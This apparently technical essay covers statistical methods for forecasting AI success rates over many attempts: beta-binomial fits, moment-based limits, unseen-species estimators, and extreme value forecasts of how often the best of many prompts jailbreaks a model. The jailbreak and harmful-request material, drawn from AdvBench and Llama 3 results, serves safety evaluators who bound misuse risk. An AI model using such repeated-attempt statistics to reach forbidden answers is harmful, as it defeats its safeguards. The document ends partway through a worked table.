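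Their fitted exponents run from 0.19 to 0.37 for the Pythia models on MATH and from 0.26 to 0.49 for the jailbreaks. They also explain why repeated jailbreaking broke Llama 3 8B faster than any power law would predict. Every request succeeded within the number of tries allowed, so no group of nearly hopeless requests slowed the average down.

The distribution of success rates on a new set of tasks may not have the right shape near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmarks often have this shape because their designers deliberately include tasks of varied difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to notice and publish a clean power law. Neither reason applies to a small set of dangerous tasks that an evaluator chose for their relevance to a threat.

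### What is wrong with a straight line

Kazdan and colleagues have four criticisms of the obvious forecasting method, which is to estimate pass@k for every k up to the number of attempts made, plot the estimates with both axes logarithmic, and extend the best-fitting straight line. The method uses a straight line because a power law is straight on those axes.

The points aren't independent, because the tester calculates all of them from the same attempts. For a single task that the model solved in some attempts and failed in others, the estimate of pass@1 determines the estimate of pass@k for every other k. A line through 100 such points looks well supported, but the points contain much less information than 100 separate measurements.

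Ordinary regression also gives the points equal weight, even though they differ in precision. For one task with a 5% success rate and 20 attempts, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for the estimate of pass@1 and 48 percentage points for the estimate of pass@20.

Some collections don't follow a power law at all, as the Llama 3 jailbreaks show. Where a power law does exist, it describes only large numbers of attempts, k. With few attempts per task, the tester may be fitting a part of the curve that has a different slope. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2, where the second term dominates only when k is large. A power law fitted to the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts 0.025% failure at 10,000 attempts, but the true rate is 0.8%, about thirty times higher.

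### Fitting the spread of difficulty instead

Kazdan and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates themselves and calculate pass@k from it. They use the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Depending on α and β, the density can be flat, peaked in the middle, or concentrated at either end. Near zero it is approximately proportional to p^(α−1), so α corresponds to the exponent a.

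The tester never sees p, only s successes in b attempts at each task. If p were known, the probability of that count would be C(b, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(b−s). Averaging this over all values of p, weighted by the beta density, gives the beta-binomial probability:

P(s successes in b attempts) = C(b, s) × Be(s + α, b − s + β) / Be(α, β)

Be(x, y) is the beta function, the integral of p^(x−1) × (1 − p)^(y−1) over p from 0 to 1. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and finds the α and β that make the product largest. Tasks with no successes need no special treatment, which matters because they provide most of the information about the distribution of success rates near zero.

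To get the forecast, the tester averages (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues had already worked out this average, and for whole numbers of attempts it is a simple product:

pass@k = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a randomly chosen task, given that all the earlier ones failed. The factors rise toward 1 because the tasks still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. For large k, the product is close to Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × k^(−α), which is the same power law as before.

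### An example: Beta(½, ½)

With α and β both equal to ½, the density is U-shaped. The model is nearly certain to succeed on many tasks and nearly certain to fail on just as many, and its average success rate on a single attempt is 50%. The factors in the product are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, and for large k the failure rate after k attempts is close to 0.564/√k.

| Attempts | Average failure rate | Share of tasks with success rate below 1/k | Straight line through 1 and 10 attempts |
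|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 20.5% | 17.6% |
| 100 | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 0.64% | 0.77% |

If every task had a success rate of 50%, the chance that 100 attempts would all fail would be less than 1 in 10^30. With the U-shaped distribution it is 5.6%, because the failure rate stays close to the share of tasks whose success rate is below 1/k, as the second and third columns show. At 10,000 attempts, the straight-line forecast in the last column overstates the failure rate by more than a third. This makes the model look less capable than it is, which is the opposite of the error in the earlier example. A tester therefore can't assume that straight-line forecasts err on the safe side.

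The fitted distribution also changes the forecast for a task the model has repeatedly failed. With Beta(½, ½), a task failed on all 20 attempts has a 29% chance of at least one success in the next 20, compared with 49% if all success rates are assumed equally likely at the start. The 29% estimate relies on results from the other tasks, so it holds only if this task is like them.

The effect of a small error in α grows with the distance of the forecast. If two fits agree on 5.6% failure at 100 attempts but have exponents of 0.4 and 0.6, they forecast about 0.9% and 0.35% at 10,000. The number of tasks also limits the forecast, because failure at 10,000 attempts depends on tasks with a success rate below 1 in 10,000, and the benchmark may not contain any. In a set of 128 tasks drawn from Beta(½, ½), the expected number of such tasks is only 0.8, and there is a 44% chance of having none.

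### Spending attempts on the hardest tasks

At large k, an easy task's exact success rate hardly matters, because the model will solve the task whether the rate is 25% or 75%. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give harder tasks more attempts. Before each attempt, their procedure picks the task with the fewest successes so far. It breaks ties by choosing the task with the fewest attempts, then at random.

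In effect, the tester tries each task until it succeeds once, then sets it aside until all the others have succeeded. Suppose 118 of 128 tasks have a success rate of 25%, the other ten are very hard, and the tester can make 10,000 attempts. Dividing the attempts equally would give each task 78. Under the adaptive rule, the 118 easy tasks use about 470 attempts in total, which leaves about 950 for each hard task if the hard ones keep failing.

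Kazdan and colleagues provide some theoretical support for the adaptive rule. They show that a simpler estimator of pass@k has the lowest variance when each task's number of attempts is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the model's chance of solving the task in one attempt. This quantity is greatest at p = 1/(2k), so for a forecast at 1,000 attempts, the tasks that should get the most attempts are those the model solves about once in 2,000 tries. The result doesn't prove that the adaptive rule is best, because it covers only the simpler estimator and a tester doesn't know p in advance.

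If the success rates follow a beta distribution, the beta-binomial fit needs no correction for the unequal numbers of attempts, because the choice of the next task depends only on results the fit already includes. If they don't, Singh and Singh advise checking the allocation of attempts and the forecast together.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Kazdan and colleagues tested the whole method on records of three to six models making 10,000 attempts per problem on each of CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests). They forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from an average of one to 100 attempts per problem, then compared the forecasts with the full records. Their method was the most accurate across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and truth) was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

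One of the rival methods was a straight-line regression, which often predicted success rates above 100%. This comparison is less damaging to the 2024 curve than it seems, because the regression that Kazdan and colleagues specify makes pass@k itself a power of k, which can grow without limit, whereas the formula of Brown and colleagues can never exceed 100%. The other was an earlier way of fitting a beta distribution, in which Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the observed success rates into bins. It put too much weight on the hardest tasks and consistently underestimated success at large k, though they had used it only to estimate the exponent.

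A simulation tested forecasts of pass@1,000 made from only 256 attempts in total, across 64 tasks with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table converts the published mean squared errors into typical errors in percentage points.

| Fitting method | Equal attempts per task | More attempts on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Binned beta | 17.4 | 5.1 |

The simulation was an easy test, since an even spread is itself a beta distribution, with α = β = 1. Errors that are small in percentage points can also be large relative to the rate being forecast. With an even spread, the expected failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 0.1%, so an error of 0.24 percentage points is more than twice the failure rate itself. At low success rates, where dangerous capabilities are likely to be, a forecast of 0.1% when the true rate is 1% would also count as a small error, though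 it is wrong by a factor of ten.

Checks on real data found relative errors in both directions. Singh and Singh used one method to estimate the true failure rates from the full records. Their beta-binomial forecasts for two Llama models on MATH and one on CodeContests were 4.5% to 29% above the upper end of the 95% interval for the true rate. On GSM8K, the forecast was at least 85 times too low. Llama-3-70B solved 126 of the 127 GSM8K problems in the public record more than 20% of the time, but solved the other in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. A smooth distribution fitted mainly to easy problems misses a single very hard one.

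The adaptive rule helps most when there are a few very hard tasks and many easy ones. When most tasks are hard, it spreads the attempts almost evenly, and Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to isolate the rule's contribution on their real datasets. The rule also helps when the model can't do some of the tasks at all. In a simulation where half the tasks were impossible, equal allocation gave those tasks too few attempts to distinguish them from hard ones, and the forecasts were too high.

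The longest forecasts in these tests went to 1,000 attempts, and 10,000 recorded attempts are too few to measure success rates much below 1 in 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Those developers' models served hundreds of millions of users, so an event too rare to appear in any of these records could still happen every day.

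### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

Like the upper limits from failed attempts, these forecasts assume that attempts are independent. Brown and colleagues made sure of this by isolating the attempts from one another, with the same prompt and settings each time. On SWE-bench Lite, one attempt was a whole session in which the model searched and edited code with tools, but it carried nothing over to the next session. (What feedback achieves within one long run is a matter of token budgets.)

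People who want a result usually keep notes on what failed. Suppose an agent's first attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the agent learns enough from each failure to raise its next chance by 0.1 percentage points. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 99.8%, compared with 63% if the agent learns nothing from its failures.

The effect on an average over many tasks can be larger, because the forecast depends on the tasks with success rates near zero, and a useful hint changes those tasks most. In the Beta(½, ½) example, 1.8% of tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 fresh attempts. If feedback raised every task's success rate to at least 1%, fewer than 0.005% would remain. The slow power-law decline would be gone, much as it was for the Llama 3 jailbreaks.

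Dependence between attempts can also make the formula too high. Attempts that share a fault, such as a badly worded prompt or a broken tool, tend to fail together, so k attempts achieve less than they would if they were independent. That error is harmless for an upper bound, but learning between attempts makes the formula too low, and running more fresh attempts in the test won't reveal the problem. An evaluator who has to cover a persistent attacker needs to let the agent keep its notes and count each whole campaign as one attempt, so the same budget covers far fewer attempts.

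### Knowing which attempt succeeded

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. This hardly matters for Lean proofs, because a proof checker can identify the correct attempt, but word problems have no such tool. On MATH, the share of problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to select one answer per problem by taking the most common answer, using a second model to score the answers, or combining the two. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting can't select a correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because a wrong answer will be more common.

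An imperfect checker helps only up to a point. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a user who keeps generating programs until one passes a set of tests. Let t be the chance that an attempt is correct and f the chance that it is wrong but passes anyway. If the tests accept every correct program, the chance that the user ends up with a correct one within k attempts is

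[t / (t + f)] × [1 − (1 − t − f)^k]

The second bracket approaches 1 as k grows, but the first doesn't depend on k. If t and f are both 1%, 500 attempts contain at least one correct program 99.3% of the time, but the user still gets a wrong program half the time.

Stroebl and colleagues measured such errors on two sets of short programming problems that have both ordinary tests and much more thorough ones. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they retried. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, though much more slowly for some models, because the easy tasks were solved early and the remaining hard ones produced more false passes. When a wrong program was counted as four times as harmful as a correct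 one was beneficial, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models compared, even if computing was free. The experiments covered only code, with tests written by people.

Pass@k with a perfect checker overestimates what someone without such a checker could achieve. This error is safe when the goal is an upper bound on misuse, and its size depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer can often see at once whether an attempt worked, so pass@k may be close to their actual success rate. But if a model gives instructions for a laboratory procedure, testing a single answer might take weeks and expensive materials, so having a thousand candidate answers would be of little use.

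The evaluator's scorer also makes mistakes, and repeated attempts magnify their effect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same program, although removing those problems changed their results little. If a scorer wrongly passes one in 1,000 attempts at a task the model can't do, the task has a 63% chance of being counted as solved after 1,000 attempts, and it will be fitted as a hard but possible task. Scorers can also reject correct work. Of the 122 CodeContests problems with known correct Python solutions, 35 had tests that those solutions failed. In the original experiment, Llama-3-70B was marked correct at least once in 10,000 attempts on all but one of the 128 GSM8K problems, and the answer key for that one was wrong.

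The forecast depends heavily on the tasks with the fewest successes, so those are the ones to check by hand. They have few passing attempts to read, and each one affects the estimate. Brown and colleagues similarly read 105 correct GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to check whether the model had reached them by luck. Over 90% followed valid reasoning. For the problems the model solved less than a tenth of the time, 11 of the 15 answers followed valid reasoning, and three of the other four matched an incorrect entry in the answer key.

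## What a fixed number of attempts cannot determine

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each task in a large set and solves half of them. At least two very different models could produce this result. A coin-flip model has a 50% chance of success on every task, so with ten attempts per task it would solve 99.9% of them. An all-or-nothing model always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, so it would still solve 50%. Adding tasks doesn't distinguish the two models, because both solve half of any large set. A second attempt at each task does, because the coin-flip model then gets one success and one failure on half the tasks, and the all-or-nothing model never does.

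Beta-binomial and power-law forecasts avoid this problem by assuming a shape for the distribution of success rates. Without that assumption, the data are usually consistent with a range of answers.

### What the counts determine

Singh and Singh prove a general version of the toy case. If a tester makes n attempts at each task, the results determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates. The j-th moment, m_j, is the average of p^j over the tasks. The first moment is the average success rate, the first two give the variance, and higher moments describe finer details of the distribution's shape.

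To see why, consider the share of tasks on which the model succeeds exactly c times. With a very large number of tasks, this share is

q_c = C(n, c) × the average of p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c)

Multiplying out the brackets gives powers of p no higher than n, so q_c depends only on m₁ to m_n. A tester who knows all the shares q₀ to q_n can also work backwards to the n moments, so the shares and the moments contain the same information. The average failure rate after k attempts is

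R(k) = the average of (1 − p)^k = 1 − k × m₁ + C(k, 2) × m₂ − … ± m_k

For k up to n, the tester knows every term in the formula. For larger k, the formula includes moments that did not affect the results. Singh and Singh complete the proof by constructing, for any n, two distributions with the same first n moments but different failure rates at every k above n. They start with a distribution in which all success rates are equally common and add a Legendre polynomial, a wavy function whose ups and downs cancel out in the first n moments.

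The unknown moments must still come from some distribution of success rates between 0 and 1, which limits R(k) to an interval. Suppose a model attempts each task twice and succeeds on neither attempt for a third of the tasks, on one attempt for another third, and on both for the rest. The three distributions below all fit these results exactly.

| Success rates | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on a quarter of the tasks, 2/3 on the rest | 66.7% | 75.0% |
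| All rates from 0 to 1 equally common | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 1 on a quarter of the tasks, 1/3 on the rest | 66.7% | 98.7% |

The top and bottom rows give the extreme values of pass@10, and every value between them fits the data equally well. Singh and Singh find the ends of the interval in the same way for any even n. Each end comes from a distribution with only n/2 + 1 different success rates. These include 0 at the end with the highest failure rate and 1 at the end with the lowest.

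A fixed number of attempts per task cannot determine even whether the failure rate falls as a power law or exponentially as attempts increase. With three attempts per task, a set of tasks in which all success rates are equally common gives the same expected results as one in which half the tasks have a success rate of 21.1% and half have 78.9%. The average chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 1% in the first set, where it falls as a power law, and about 1 in 40 billion in the second, where it falls exponentially. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts per task. They also show that two distributions of success rates can produce identical counts but lead to power laws with different exponents. A fitted exponent therefore depends on the assumed distribution, however many tasks the tester used.

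The underlying fact about moments appears in earlier work. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) studied problems such as estimating how flu risk varies across a population from five years of records per person. They proved that with t observations per person, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4t) in the estimated distribution of risks, however many people the records cover. For 16 attempts per task, that minimum is about 1.6 percentage points.

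### When the interval shrinks to a point

In some cases the first n moments allow only one distribution, so the tester knows pass@k for every k. Two attempts per task are enough for this with both models in the toy case. The coin-flip model's results give m₁ = 1/2 and m₂ = 1/4, so the variance is zero and every task must have a success rate of 50%. The all-or-nothing model's results give m₁ = m₂, which is possible only if every success rate is 0 or 1.

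More generally, n attempts are enough if the tasks have at most n/2 different success rates, with 0 and 1 counting as half a rate each. Real tasks rarely fit this pattern, and a test on a limited number of tasks couldn't confirm that they did. But real success rates can come close enough to it to make the interval extremely narrow.

### The intervals on real data

Singh and Singh calculated intervals for four combinations of model and benchmark, using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. They treated the share of successful attempts at each problem as its true success rate. They then assumed an unlimited supply of such problems and worked out what a tester would see after 16 or 64 attempts at each one, and which failure rates at 1,000 attempts would be consistent with those results. The unlimited supply removes ordinary sampling noise, so the width of each interval comes only from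 the number of attempts per problem.

Some problems had no successes in 10,000 attempts. The table uses the *raw* convention, which gives those problems a success rate of exactly zero.

| Model and problems | Failure at 16 attempts | Failure at 1,000 | Interval from 16 attempts | Interval from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
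| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.80% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per problem, the data for Llama-3-8B on MATH are equally consistent with the model eventually solving nearly every problem and with it never solving a sixth of them. With 64 attempts, the interval for the share it would eventually solve is only 0.2 percentage points wide. For GSM8K and CodeContests, the interval is so narrow that both ends round to the same figure. Singh and Singh chose these four cases for contrast and make no claim about how wide such intervals usually are.

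Tasks with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n cause much of the difficulty. For 16 attempts and a forecast at 1,000, that means rates between roughly 0.1% and 6%. The model usually fails such a task 16 times in a row, but would probably solve it within 1,000 attempts. The number of these tasks is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't determine the interval's width. In an artificial set of 128 tasks, Singh and Singh kept the nine hardest fixed and changed only the success rates of the 119 easy ones. The failure rate at 1,000 attempts stayed the same, but the interval's relative width varied by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts per task and by more than 10^16 with 64. This is probably because the known moments have to describe the easy tasks as well as the hard ones, and easy tasks that are all alike take fewer moments to describe.

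### Why 64 attempts do so much better than 16

A result from approximation theory explains most of this improvement. With n attempts per task, the first n moments are determined, and so is the average of any polynomial in p of degree n or less. If one of these polynomials is within ε of (1 − p)^k for every p from 0 to 1, the tester knows R(k) to within ε, whatever the distribution of success rates.

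Sachdeva and Vishnoi construct such polynomials in *Approximation Theory and the Design of Fast Algorithms* (2013). Applied to failure rates, their construction gives an ε equal to the chance that the numbers of heads and tails in 2k fair coin flips differ by more than 2n. For k = 1,000 and n = 64, this is the chance of a difference of more than 128 in 2,000 flips, which is about 0.4%. Sixty-four attempts per task therefore always determine the failure rate at 1,000 attempts to within about 0.4 percentage points. With n = 16, the difference only has to exceed 32, which has a 46% chance, so the same argument guarantees almost nothing.

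The number of attempts this requires grows with the square root of k. To determine the failure rate to within one percentage point, 58 attempts per task are enough for k = 1,000, about 180 for 10,000, and about 1,800 for a million. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Approximating Monomials via Optimal Quantum Tsallis Entropy Estimation* (2025) presents Sachdeva and Vishnoi's proof that no other polynomial avoids this square-root growth, so in the worst case a tester can't avoid it either.

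This is less helpful than it sounds, because an error of one percentage point is large if the capability is dangerous at a success rate of 0.1%, and because the tester has to know the shares q₀ to q_n with extraordinary precision. When Singh and Singh ran their 64-attempt calculations with 16 digits, a standard precision for computers, they could not resolve any of the four cases, and they used 120 digits for the published intervals. A test on 128 problems gives these shares to only one or two digits. Tian and colleagues prove a guarantee for recovering the whole distribution, but the number of units it requires to control this sampling noise grows exponentially with the number of observations of each unit.

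The GSM8K case shows how much the unlimited supply of problems matters. Almost all of the failure rate at 1,000 attempts comes from the single very hard problem among the 127. With unlimited copies of that problem, the tester would see a success within 64 attempts on about 8% of them, and could work out the success rate from that. A real tester has only one copy and will most likely see 64 failures. Those failures are consistent with an impossible problem, which would make the failure rate 0.79% at any number of attempts. They are also consistent with a success rate of 4%, in which case the model would almost certainly solve it within 1,000 attempts.

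### Where the beta-binomial forecasts fell

Singh and Singh fitted their beta-binomial forecasts to the results expected from 64 attempts per problem. The comparison below with the full record uses the *Jeffreys* convention, which adds half a success and half a failure to each problem's results, so a problem with no successes in 10,000 attempts has an estimated success rate of about 1 in 20,000.

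| Model and problems | Failure at 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |

Relative to the central estimates, the MATH forecasts overstate the remaining failures by a third for the smaller model and by more than two fifths for the larger one. The GSM8K forecast is about 210 times too low, which makes the model look stronger than it is. The MATH errors are smaller, but they are the worrying ones for an upper bound on capability because they make the models look weaker than they are.

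The treatment of zero counts matters most on CodeContests, where the model never solved 87 of 140 problems. Under the raw convention, the failure rate at 1,000 attempts is 71.3%, so a forecast of 72.3% would look almost right. Much of that agreement would come from treating the 87 problems as impossible, but 10,000 failed attempts cannot show that a problem is impossible.

For Llama-3-8B on MATH, the forecast of 8.7% is also well outside the interval of 6.63% to 6.83% that the 64-attempt results allow. The two figures use different conventions for zero counts, but on MATH the choice of convention shifts the failure rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. So the forecast conflicts with the data it was fitted to, and a tester with enough problems could discover this without making any attempts beyond the 64th. An identified interval can therefore reveal a bad fit, but if the forecast falls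 inside the interval, the data give no reason to prefer it to the other values there.

### A guarantee for a limited number of tasks

Singh and Singh provide one interval that allows for sampling noise and assumes nothing about the distribution of success rates. Suppose the tester draws N tasks at random and makes n attempts at each. The share of tasks with no success is an estimate of R(n), and the Clopper–Pearson method turns it into a 95% interval from a to b. Then, for any k of at least n, with the same 95% confidence,

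a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b

To derive this, let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that n attempts at a task all fail. The chance that k attempts all fail is then X^(k/n). Since X is between 0 and 1 and k/n is at least 1, X^(k/n) is at most X. Its average is therefore at most R(n), the average of X, which gives the upper end. The lower end follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Raising X to a power of at least 1 is convex, so the average of X^(k/n) is at least R(n)^(k/n).

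The models in the toy case correspond to the two ends. Failure falls to R(n)^(k/n) if all tasks are equally hard, as for the coin-flip model, and stays at R(n) if the model can never solve the tasks it failed, as for the all-or-nothing model.

The interval is very wide. Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 tests for each of their four cases, using the original number of problems, 16 attempts at each, and the raw convention. For Llama-3-8B on MATH, the typical interval for failure at 1,000 attempts ran from about 10^−38 to 41.7%, and the true value was 6.7%. On CodeContests it ran from about 1 in 10 million to 89.9%, though the model had failed all 16 attempts on most of the problems. The low end of the failure rate sets the upper limit on capability, and it is practically zero in all four cases. An interval that used all the counts, instead of only the number of tasks with no success, would be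 narrower. Singh and Singh describe how to construct one but did not do so.

The guarantee is more useful when the model fails every attempt at every task, which is a common result in tests for dangerous capabilities. A one-sided 95% limit is then

pass@k ≤ 1 − 0.05^(k/(n × N))

The limit on average pass@1,000 across many tasks is calculated in the same way as the limit for a single task, except that the failures on all the tasks count together. With 16 failures on each of 100 tasks, average pass@1,000 could still be as high as 85%. To bring the limit below 10%, the tester needs about 28,400 failures in total, or 284 on each of the 100 tasks. The limit applies to the average over the population that the tasks came from, so the model could still be likely to succeed on a few tasks in that population. It also requires the tasks to be drawn at random, whereas evaluators usually choose dangerous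 tasks by hand.

### Butterflies and unsolved tasks

Statisticians have studied a similar problem since the 1940s, when the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, report that Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. A formula that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 alternately adds and subtracts these numbers (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ...) and predicts 75 new species. For a second expedition t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species caught i times by t^i before adding or subtracting.

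In a benchmark, each species corresponds to a task, each day of trapping to one attempt at every task, and catching a species to solving that task. The new species on a second expedition correspond to the tasks that the AI model solves for the first time in further attempts. Orlitsky and colleagues include a statistical model with this structure, in which each species has its own chance of turning up in each sample.

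The formula works when the second expedition is no longer than the first. For longer expeditions, the factors t^i grow so fast that random variation in the counts overwhelms the estimate. Extending 16 attempts to 1,000 means t = 61.5, and a single task solved in all 16 attempts would contribute a term of about 10^28. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce the influence of these terms and extend the method to values of t proportional to the logarithm of the original sample size. They also prove that no method can work for much larger t on every possible distribution. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) follows earlier researchers in assuming a power law for longer expeditions. Forecasters of pass@k often assume a power law too, for the same reason.

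The comparison holds for hard tasks, which behave like rare species, but not for easy ones. A task that the model solved in all 16 attempts can't be solved for the first time later, yet Good and Toulmin's formula subtracts one from the forecast for it. Orlitsky and colleagues also state their error guarantee relative to the expected number of catches on the second expedition, including repeat catches. For 128 tasks with an average success rate of 50%, the expected number of successes in another 16 attempts at each is 1,024, so an error that is small by comparison could still exceed the number of tasks.

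The reason for the limit also differs. In the standard butterfly model, a species can turn up any number of times, and the formula is correct on average for every t, so it fails only because of noise. A task can't have more than n successes in n attempts, so the higher moments remain unknown even without noise. But the tester knows how many tasks there are, while Corbet didn't know how many species there were. The tester can therefore use the number of unsolved tasks as an upper bound on how many new ones the model could solve.

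### The case for fitted forecasts

The main defence of fitted forecasts is that they have predicted results that weren't used to fit them, as they did in tests by Kazdan and colleagues. Kazdan and colleagues don't claim that success rates follow a beta distribution. They note that even with unlimited attempts at a fixed set of problems, the forecast converges to a value that may differ from the true pass@k, because the fitted curve may not match the benchmark. Singh and Singh accept accuracy on held-out results as evidence for such a forecast, and say their own results neither validate nor refute the beta-binomial method in general.

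This defence has some merit, since an interval from 0.09% to 16.8% is of little help in a decision and a forecast with a typical error of a third would be much more useful. But the method's accuracy on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests is evidence about a new set of tasks only if the hard tasks in the new set are distributed similarly, and a single unusual problem ruined the forecast on GSM8K. A tester can run a partial check by forecasting pass@64 from 16 of the 64 attempts at each task and comparing the forecast with the full results. A poor match would be a reason to reject the method, but a good match would be weaker evidence in its favour, because distributions that agree up to 64 attempts can differ at 1,000.

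The theorem has limits, which Singh and Singh acknowledge. It assumes independent attempts, the same number for every task, and tasks drawn at random from a population. On a fixed list of named tasks, each task's results depend on its own success rate, so in principle any two different lists of rates would produce some set of results with different probabilities. But a tester gets only one set of results, and 16 failures on a task are almost as likely at a success rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 10,000.

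Someone planning a test often has to choose between more tasks and more attempts at each task. A total of 8,192 attempts allows 16 attempts at each of 512 tasks or 64 at each of 128. More tasks reduce sampling noise and make the test more likely to include a rare, very hard task. More attempts per task narrow the range of answers that would remain even with unlimited tasks. For a forecast at 1,000 attempts, the MATH results suggest that 16 per task is too few.

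## The worst case among many different prompts

A large population of users writes many different prompts, each with its own probability of getting a forbidden answer from the model. Repeating a prompt doesn't change that probability. If it is 1 in a million, a user who sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 0.1% chance of getting the answer. But if one of 100,000 other users writes a prompt that works 30% of the time, that user will probably succeed within a few tries. The evaluator therefore needs to know how high the best prompt's success probability rises as the number of prompts grows.

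Here, the set-ups in E differ only in their prompts. A forecast for the best prompt depends on the highest success rates, unlike a forecast of pass@k, which depends on the tasks with the lowest. A test with 1,000 prompts will probably miss a kind of prompt that turns up once in a million, so the tester has to extrapolate. The tester can do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

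### How the maximum of many draws behaves

Give each prompt a score x that is higher the better the prompt works, and let S(x) be the share of prompts that score above x. The highest of n independently drawn scores is at most x only if all n are, so

P(highest ≤ x) = (1 − S(x))^n ≈ e^(−n × S(x))

If S(x) is the fraction of prompts that score above x, the probability that none of n sampled prompts does so is close to 0 where S(x) is much larger than 1/n, and close to 1 where S(x) is much smaller. The highest score therefore usually falls near Q(n), the score that one prompt in n exceeds. If S falls exponentially, as C × e^(−x/β), then Q(n) = β × ln(Cn), and every tenfold increase in n raises Q(n) by about 2.3β. The logarithm of S plotted against x is then a straight line, which a tester can fit to a small sample and extend.

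Few distributions are exactly exponential, but their tails have a limited number of shapes. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the maximum of n samples, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a distribution as n grows, that distribution has one of three forms. Power-law tails lead to the Fréchet form, and many distributions with a finite upper end lead to the reversed Weibull. The Gumbel form covers many cases in between, including the exponential and normal distributions. In the Gumbel case, a limited stretch of the far tail is roughly exponential, so we can use the largest values in a sample to predict the maximum of a larger one.

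The scores used for the fit are "in the tail" if they are high enough for this approximation to hold. For a normal distribution, the 1-in-100 score is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and the 1-in-1,000 score is 3.09. A straight line through them puts the 1-in-100,000 score at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. A line through the 1-in-2 and 1-in-10 scores, which are not in the tail, would put it at 8.6.

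### From probabilities to a straight line

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this theory to language models. They first measure each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is producing one exact piece of text, they can calculate this chance from the model's output probabilities in a single pass. If the behaviour can take many forms, they sample many answers and count how many show it. The elicitation probability is informative even if no answer in an ordinary test would have shown the behaviour.

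They then convert each probability p to a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A line fitted to p or to log p would eventually predict a probability above 100%. The score avoids this because it can take any value from minus infinity to plus infinity. It is −1.93 for a probability of 0.1%, −0.83 for 10%, 0.37 for 50% and 4.60 for 99%.

The central assumption is that the logarithm of S is a straight line for high scores:

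log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores. The i-th highest of m test prompts counts as a score that a share i/(m + 1) of prompts would reach. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives the forecast for n prompts:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−Q)).

The paper's case for a Gumbel tail rests partly on the theorem and partly on an analogy. When developers train a model with more compute, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right text (−log p) falls roughly as a power law. Trying more prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so −log p for the best prompt might fall in the same way, and the fitted line implies that it does. The analogy makes a Gumbel tail plausible but doesn't prove it, and the theorem alone allows two other tail shapes.

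### An example of the fit

Suppose a tester measures 999 prompts. To keep the sums short, this example fits the five highest scores instead of ten.

| Rank | Success probability | Score ψ | Assigned share of prompts | Log of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | −1.364 | 1 in 1,000 | −6.908 |
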